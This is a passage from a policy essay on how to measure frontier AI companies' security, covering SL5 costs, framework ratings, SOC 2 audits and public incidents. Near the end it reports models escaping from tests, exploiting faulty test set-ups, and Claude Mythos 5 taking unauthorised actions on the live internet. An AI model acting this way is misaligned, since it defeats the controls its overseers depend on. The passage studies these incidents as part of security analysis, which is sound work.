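Ladish guessed in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. Anthropic's costs in the first half of 2026 were about $17.0 billion, so a third would have been $5.7 billion. At $1 million a year each, 265 security staff, the low end of Anthropic's old range, would cost $132 million over six months. The SL5 figure is 43 times as large, but both could be right because they concern different attackers.

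Nevo proposes SL5 data centres that the US government would own and run in partnership with companies, and estimates that full-scale facilities would need "tens of billions" in funding. The estimate appears to cover whole facilities, and a large AI data centre can cost tens of billions of dollars even with ordinary security. Nevo doesn't separate the extra cost of SL5 from the rest, so it could be a small part of the total or most of it.

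Thiergart and colleagues give the attacker's budget as $1 billion but give no cost for the defence, which could be higher or lower. An attacker needs only one route that works and can reuse tools from earlier operations, while the defender has to protect every route. But a developer can make some attacks nearly impossible at modest cost, for instance by physically limiting how much data can leave a building.

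Slower research may be the largest burden of SL5. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay by a member of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, says researchers would have to wait for approval to run experiments, and would have less access to the newest models and fewer colleagues they could discuss results with. The essay argues that safety research could suffer more than other work, because much of it depends on probing the most capable model available. If strict security made 1,000 researchers 20% less productive, the company would lose the equivalent of 200 researchers' work, and that loss would not appear in any security budget.

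In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. Its prototypes of highly secured systems were meant to measure how much such security reduces productivity, but the roadmap doesn't give a result. That figure would be one of the most useful a developer could publish about high security.

### How outside raters grade security

Stelling and colleagues made the most detailed public comparison of companies' promises. Most of the team works at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They graded 12 frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment earned a higher score than a phrase such as "we may consider", and several researchers checked the scores for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of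 18%.

Scores for security measures varied more than those for any other way of reducing risk. Amazon came first with 74%, followed by Microsoft with 49%. Anthropic and OpenAI each had 40%, Meta had 10%, and xAI and the South Korean company Naver had 0%.

Amazon scored well because its framework has nearly three pages on its security infrastructure, including named encryption standards. Much of that infrastructure belongs to its cloud business, which also hosts models for Anthropic. Some of Anthropic's models may therefore have the same protections that earned Amazon its score, so the gap between 74% and 40% doesn't mean that Amazon's models are almost twice as secure.

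The results also depend on which part of security the rater looks at. Meta scored 75% for stating how secure its models should be at each level of danger, but only 10% for describing how it would achieve this. OpenAI scored 10% for the goal and 40% for the measures, so either criterion alone would give the wrong impression of both companies.

The main limitation, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, is that they graded only the published frameworks. A company with excellent security would score badly if its framework was short, and a company that broke its detailed promises would still score well. They cite xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without the report on test results that its framework had led readers to expect. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall. Their assessment of Anthropic covers version 2.2 of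 its policy, so the 40% is now out of date.

Raters have also placed companies on RAND's scale, usually with much less explanation. In February 2024, Ladish put most developers between SL2 and SL3. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and added that no company states this publicly. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from spring 2026, put the companies at roughly SL3 with a few SL4 measures. The Financial Times report of December 2026 placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3.

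These ratings hardly changed in nearly three years, although the companies' investment in security almost certainly grew a great deal. Anthropic's security team had already grown from two part-time people in 2022 to a few dozen by early 2024, according to Ladish, who was one of the two. The company planned to double it soon after. RAND's scale has only five levels, and the gap between SL3 and SL4 is so large that a company at SL3 could multiply its security budget several times without reaching SL4. The raters may also have influenced each other, since they all had limited information and used the same RAND study.

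### What an audit can establish

An auditor can see things that outside raters can't, such as access records and internal plans. The most common evidence of their security that technology companies give customers is a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm checks a company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months to a year. OpenAI and Anthropic both have Type 2 reports.

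A good Type 2 report is solid evidence that a company does what it says. If the company says it removes a departing employee's access within a day, the auditor will check a sample of departures. These checks matter because many break-ins start with routine lapses like failing to remove access.

An audit that checks only a sample can miss errors, and a single error might expose the model weights. Suppose a company made 2,000 changes to access rights in a year and got 40 of them (2%) wrong. An auditor who checks 25 at random has a 60% chance of finding no errors (0.98²⁵).

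The company also decides which systems the audit covers. A report on the service customers use may leave out the clusters where researchers train new models. Even a report that included them would be incomplete. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing standards don't adequately cover the checkpoints developers save during training. It also says that monitoring methods designed for ordinary office systems may not be able to handle the volume of data in an AI cluster.

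A red team can prove that a company's defences have a weakness by getting past them, but a failed attempt shows only that this team could not get in within the time and rules it had. Nevo argues that commercial testers can't replicate state hackers' techniques, and wants American intelligence and military agencies to run quarterly tests instead. If Nevo is right about commercial testers, their tests can provide good evidence about SL3 but rather little about SL5.

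Anthropic's 2025 policy called for plans that would combine independent checks of its threat assessment, an audit of sampled controls, and regular test attacks by well-known outside experts. Together, these would provide far more information than a SOC 2 report. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic and OpenAI at 25% each on outside verification of their security, because their commitments were incomplete, and found nothing substantive at the other ten companies.

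More audits should follow soon. Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they know exactly what the auditors should check. This may not be a problem, because an audit takes months and its scope can change. But early results may be hard to compare, because one auditor might test protection against weight theft while another mainly reviews how managers approve new models. The commitments are voluntary, and no Chinese developer is on the list.

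The cost of an audit is unlikely to be an obstacle. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates, with very high uncertainty, that a basic audit of an AI developer's safety and security would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A deeper audit lasting several months might cost $1 million or more, and continuous access with specialised technical checks could cost several million dollars a year. For a company with 400 security staff costing $1 million each, the basic audit would add less than 0.2% to that spending.

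The auditors' access could be more useful than their verdict for measuring security staffing. They could compare the company's staff list with its own definition of security work, confirm a headcount, and publish it as a broad range. Nothing in the announced commitments suggests that they will, but the companies could ask for this at little extra cost.

### What incidents show

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, and none seems to have come to light since. This depends on whether theft includes leaks that didn't require anyone to break into the developer's systems. RAND had already counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. In 2023 somebody posted Meta's LLaMA weights online after Meta had shared them with approved researchers. In 2024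 an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral leaked a model that the customer was testing.

Several lesser incidents became public in 2026. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists three at Anthropic. In March, a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about the unreleased Mythos Preview model, and later that month the company accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April, an unauthorised group reportedly used Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. The commentary concludes that Anthropic's baseline security is low.

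That conclusion is too strong for this evidence. Two of the three incidents were publishing mistakes, and using a model is not the same as copying its weights. The April incident is more serious because it shows that people outside the company could access a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. The commentary mentions one older incident at OpenAI, from 2023, and none at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. These companies may have better security than Anthropic, or they may have noticed or disclosed fewer incidents.

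A short list of incidents may also reflect luck. Suppose one company has a 5% chance of having its model weights stolen in any year and another has a 20% chance. The first has an 86% chance of avoiding theft for three years (0.95³), and the second has a 51% chance (0.8³). Three years without a theft are only about 1.7 times as likely at the first company, so they are weak evidence of better security.

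Poor detection is the most worrying explanation, especially where states are involved. Many of RAND's national security experts said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most long-running intrusions go undiscovered for years. The public record is therefore least complete for the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are supposed to stop. Disclosure laws don't fill this gap, because a company can't report a theft it hasn't noticed.

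Spending on detection can make a company look less secure. Suppose a company has ten intrusions in a year and notices two of them. It then hires more analysts, who stop some attacks early and notice most of the rest. The next year it has six intrusions and notices five. Known incidents have more than doubled, although actual intrusions have fallen by 40%.

Similarly, Anthropic found the three incidents it reported in July 2026 only because it went back to look after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. Until then, Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on just a sample of its test records, after the tests were over. A later search of internal tests found several more faulty set-ups that models had exploited, but none that had led to a break-in elsewhere.

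Anthropic had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several, and it called this "a failure of operational security". RAND asks for two independent layers at SL3, though its levels concern the protection of weights, and these tests ran on an outside organisation's systems. The incidents are good evidence that Anthropic supervised outside testing poorly, but they are little help in judging whether a thief could take its weights or how large its security team is.

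The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate incident in August. During one of its tests, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so it did not have to get past any barrier. Analysts could disagree about whether this was a security incident or purely an alignment failure, so incident counts, like staff counts, need a definition before anyone can compare them.

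### Should outcomes replace staff and budget counts?

Some people would rather ignore headcounts and assess only how well protected a company is. The case for this is strong in principle. Employing 500 security staff doesn't make the public safer if an attacker can still take the company's model weights. A rule based on staff numbers would reward a company for hiring people it doesn't need, and would penalise one that replaced manual checks with better software. It would also encourage companies to relabel existing employees as security staff, which would be easy because the definitions are so vague.

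A required security level avoids these problems. A company could meet it with a large team, a small team with strict access limits, or a more expensive cloud contract. Regulators would not need to decide whether an engineer who maintains a login service counts as security staff.

No one has a reliable way to measure how secure a company is. Experts disagree about what SL4 and SL5 require, the best public ratings are based on documents, and the most important failures may stay hidden for years. Companies can also redefine their security levels, as Anthropic did when it narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 covered. Staff and spending figures are imperfect, but an auditor can check them against payroll records and invoices.

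Inputs also give earlier warning than outcome ratings. Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on measures that a company has to plan years in advance, such as secure buildings and chips with new protective features. Suppose two developers are both rated SL3 today, but only one has ordered the buildings and worked with chip makers on the new features. Only that developer could reach SL5 by 2029, and its spending would show the difference now, while the ratings would not.

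Nevo also argues for looking at spending because a company suffers only part of the harm if someone steals or sabotages its model, so it will tend to invest less in security than would be best for society. A government that wanted to correct this would need to know roughly how large the shortfall was, which it couldn't learn from a security level.

Some measures fall between inputs and outcomes and avoid the worst problems of both. Examples are the number of people who can read a model's weights, the share of critical software flaws that a company fixes within a week, and how long its staff take to notice a red team. A company can measure all of these, an auditor can check them, and they are more closely related to protection than a budget is. Companies can still manipulate them. A company could cut the number of employees with access from 500 to 30 while leaving hundreds of automated accounts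 that can read the same files, so the count would have to include those accounts.
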